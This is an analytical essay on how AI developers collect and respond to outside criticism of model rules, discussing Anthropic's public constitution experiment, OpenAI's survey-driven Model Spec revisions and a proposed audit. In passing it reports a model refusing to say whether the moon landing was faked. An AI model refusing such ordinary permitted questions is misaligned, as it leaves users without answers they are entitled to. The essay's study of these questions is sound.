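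An organised campaign might manufacture doubt about a settled rule by sending 5,000 copies of the same complaint, so the developer should count distinct arguments, not messages. The developer might also manufacture doubt itself. If mocking jokes keep users chatting for longer, it could respond to each objection to them by announcing another study. Setting a date for the decision, and using the more cautious rule until then, would make delay less attractive.

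In a dispute over the joke, Borgerson's requirement to disclose competing interests would apply to a manager whose bonus depends on how long users chat. The manager's claim that users enjoy the joke might still be true, but the others would know to check it. Raters can also have competing interests, for instance if the developer pays them a bonus for agreeing with each other.

Borgerson's rule that outside critics need to share only one standard is also useful here. A user who rejects most of the developer's guidelines but agrees that a model shouldn't humiliate people could criticise the joke, and the developer couldn't dismiss her criticism because of their other disagreements.

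Medical researchers often register a trial before it starts, which makes it harder to change what they are measuring after seeing the results. A developer could similarly announce, before consulting anyone, which rules it is willing to change and what kind of result would persuade it. Otherwise it can adopt the suggestions it already liked and call the rest impractical.

### A constitution from the public

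Two developers have let people outside the company influence written rules and published how they did it. The first was Anthropic. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 1,002 adults in the United States what rules an AI chatbot should follow (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample matched the country's adults by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family.

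Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements. Some of the statements removed as irrelevant expressed serious views, such as the demand that an AI report illegal activity, which the researchers excluded because the model had no means of doing so.

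An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus, which is the product of the proportions of each group that agreed with it:

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The final constitution included statements that scored at least 0.723. Huang and colleagues chose this threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, not because weaker agreement would have been inadequate.

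Multiplying the proportions protects each group from principles that it rejects. However, it doesn't help a minority get a principle adopted when the majority is lukewarm about it. If 90% of one group and 60% of the other wanted a rule against mocking jokes, the rule would score 0.54 and fail. A small minority might not even count as a group, because its members could vote like everyone else on most statements.

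About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

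The experiment therefore went from changed rules to a tested model, the part of the process that developers can most easily neglect. It did less to gather and answer criticism. Participants suggested rules for a new constitution and didn't criticise Anthropic's existing one, although the researchers had based seven of their 21 sample statements on it. People who disliked a statement could vote against it or write another, but its author had no way to answer them. The resulting model was also a research model, so the experiment shows that public input can change a model's behaviour, but not that it changed the rules for a product.

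### OpenAI's survey and its Model Spec

OpenAI came closer to collecting criticism of rules already in use. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that by February 2025 it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The participants, who could all read English, ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices.

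The participants ranked replies without reading the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same replies by applying the Spec, and researchers looked for where the two sets of rankings differed. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

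The 80% figure is weak evidence that people agree with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec. To measure that influence, OpenAI could have the model rank the replies without the Spec. If it still agreed with people 78% of the time, very little of the agreement would be due to the Spec. The 80% figure is also an average, so there could still be a dissatisfied minority. If a tenth of the participants agreed only 40% of the time and everyone else about 84%, the average would still be 80%.

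OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model proposed new wording and kept whatever brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It says changes that affected rules with more authority were less likely to succeed.

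At least one proposal changed the wording of a rule. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), which summarises OpenAI's results, gives both versions. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", so it was unclear whether an advertisement about a particular politician counted as general. The new one allows political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them.

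OpenAI didn't adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI's summary, OpenAI said this fitted its existing intentions but needed more research and product work first.

Under Longino's condition, declining a proposal for a stated reason can count as uptake. The reason for refusing tailored political messages is good, because a participant judging a single message can't see what would happen if a campaign sent ten million of them. The answer on erotica is incomplete until OpenAI returns to the question. OpenAI adopted a change that clarified an existing rule but none of the proposals that would have allowed more.

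Sixteen days after the survey results appeared, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 12 September 2025 listed improvements to the Spec based on this public input. But OpenAI says it never checked its final proposals with the participants, so nobody knows whether those who had disagreed about political content thought the new wording addressed their concerns.

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. In March 2026 it explained that any employee may propose a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Vendor raters would have to use the same feedback channels as the public. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, describes a reorganisation around five values, including harm minimisation and care.

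Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. This could make some criticism harder, because a user can easily show that a reply broke a rule against sarcasm, but she has to defend her interpretation of "care" to show that a reply lacked it. The article also reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, other developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. A person whom the model mocks in somebody else's conversation has no part in this arrangement, although the model is supposed to consider her circumstances.

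### An audit of the four conditions

An outside auditor can check a pool by looking for one or two measurable signs of each condition. Developers can fake all of these signs, so the auditor also needs to know what a fake would look like.

| Condition | Signs to measure | Evidence to ask for | How a developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | Share of raters who can explain how to object; number of objections per 1,000 hours of work | The rating interface, the full log of objections, and a survey of raters that the vendor doesn't run | Open a forum that nobody with authority reads |
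| Uptake | Share of objections that receive a specific answer within 30 days; share of rule changes followed by new ratings and a model test | Dated versions of the guidelines linked to objections, old and new labels, test results | Count corrected typing errors as accepted objections; test the model only on the new rule's own examples |
| Public standards | How closely outsiders who use the published rules reproduce the raters' labels | The instructions that raters actually used, with every earlier version | Publish broad principles and keep the working instructions private |
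| Tempered equality | Whether an objection succeeds as often when it comes from a rater as from an employee; whether raters who object get further work as often as others | A test with identical objections under different names, and records of who received work | Appoint a rater to a committee without giving her a vote; let the vendor drop people who object |

A developer might agree to every objection to keep people quiet, so a high acceptance rate isn't necessarily a good sign. The auditor can test for this by having raters submit twenty objections over several months, half of which identify real mistakes in the guidelines and half of which are unfounded. A developer that accepts eight of the sound objections and one of the unfounded ones is responding to reasons, while one that accepts nine of each is agreeing regardless of merit.

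An auditor can use records of who gets work to detect whether raters are being punished for objecting, even if nobody admits it. Suppose 200 raters have objected to a guideline and 70% of them receive another contract, compared with 85% of 200 similar raters who haven't objected. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 trials. The auditor would still have to rule out other explanations, such as objectors working more slowly.

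Some of the evidence is outside the guidelines. Sarkar and Faik suggest finding out who can make binding decisions, and how they justify them, by studying policy statements, records of decisions and leaders' communications, and by interviewing and observing people. An auditor should also ask who can change the model's behaviour without changing the rules. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of xAI, whose model Grok made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. xAI's risk management document, published that August, described no measures to prevent such changes.

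Many developers would have failed the audit on public standards in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found that, as of November, no detailed specification of model behaviour was available from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

### OpenAI's pool under the audit

OpenAI's 2025 survey is a good case for the audit because the company has released much of the data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants used to judge replies. The dataset covers 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, some prepared by the researchers and others written by participants. Participants rated each criterion they saw from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).

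The pool does best on public standards. Anyone may copy the Model Spec, and the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI keeps a public history of its changes. The institute also notes that OpenAI's usage policy overrides the Spec if the two conflict, so a critic has to read both. The main weakness is that participants never saw the rules their answers would help change.

The pool is much weaker as a forum. Nobody else saw the criteria that a participant wrote, so nobody could support or dispute them. This also reduced their influence, because the version of the dataset that keeps all the criteria weights each one by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a prepared criterion a 10, its weight is 20, but if one participant notices something the researchers missed, writes a criterion for it and gives it a 10, its weight is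 only 10, even though nobody has disagreed with it.

OpenAI's record on uptake is mixed. It changed the Spec and gave reasons for refusing some proposals. In March 2026 it released tests of how well its models follow each part of the Spec. To finish tracing the change to the rule on political content, an auditor would ask for results of such tests from before and after the change.

OpenAI did not ask the critics about its new wording. It could have shown the wording to the 685 original participants who returned for a second study by Hitzig and colleagues, which also included 297 new people. The study instead tested whether the criteria predicted which of two replies people would prefer, and they did so a little over 60% of the time. The criteria were better at predicting the average ranking of the whole group, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order.

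The audit is least favourable on tempered equality. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decision. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria for each prompt and drops any that conflict with them. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the pool. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the reply to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women, while another wanted no moral commentary. In the short version, the model should "mention how polygyny affects gender equality" in a neutral tone, and nothing shows that the participants disagreed.

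OpenAI could improve the forum cheaply by having other people rate the criteria that participants wrote. Assuming everyone who judged a prompt saw the same six prepared criteria, participants added about nine criteria per prompt, or roughly 9,300 in all. Having ten people rate each of these, at ten seconds a rating, would take about 260 hours and cost around $4,000 at $15.50 an hour. Tempered equality would require more than money, because OpenAI would have to give people outside the company a binding say over at least some of the model's default behaviour.
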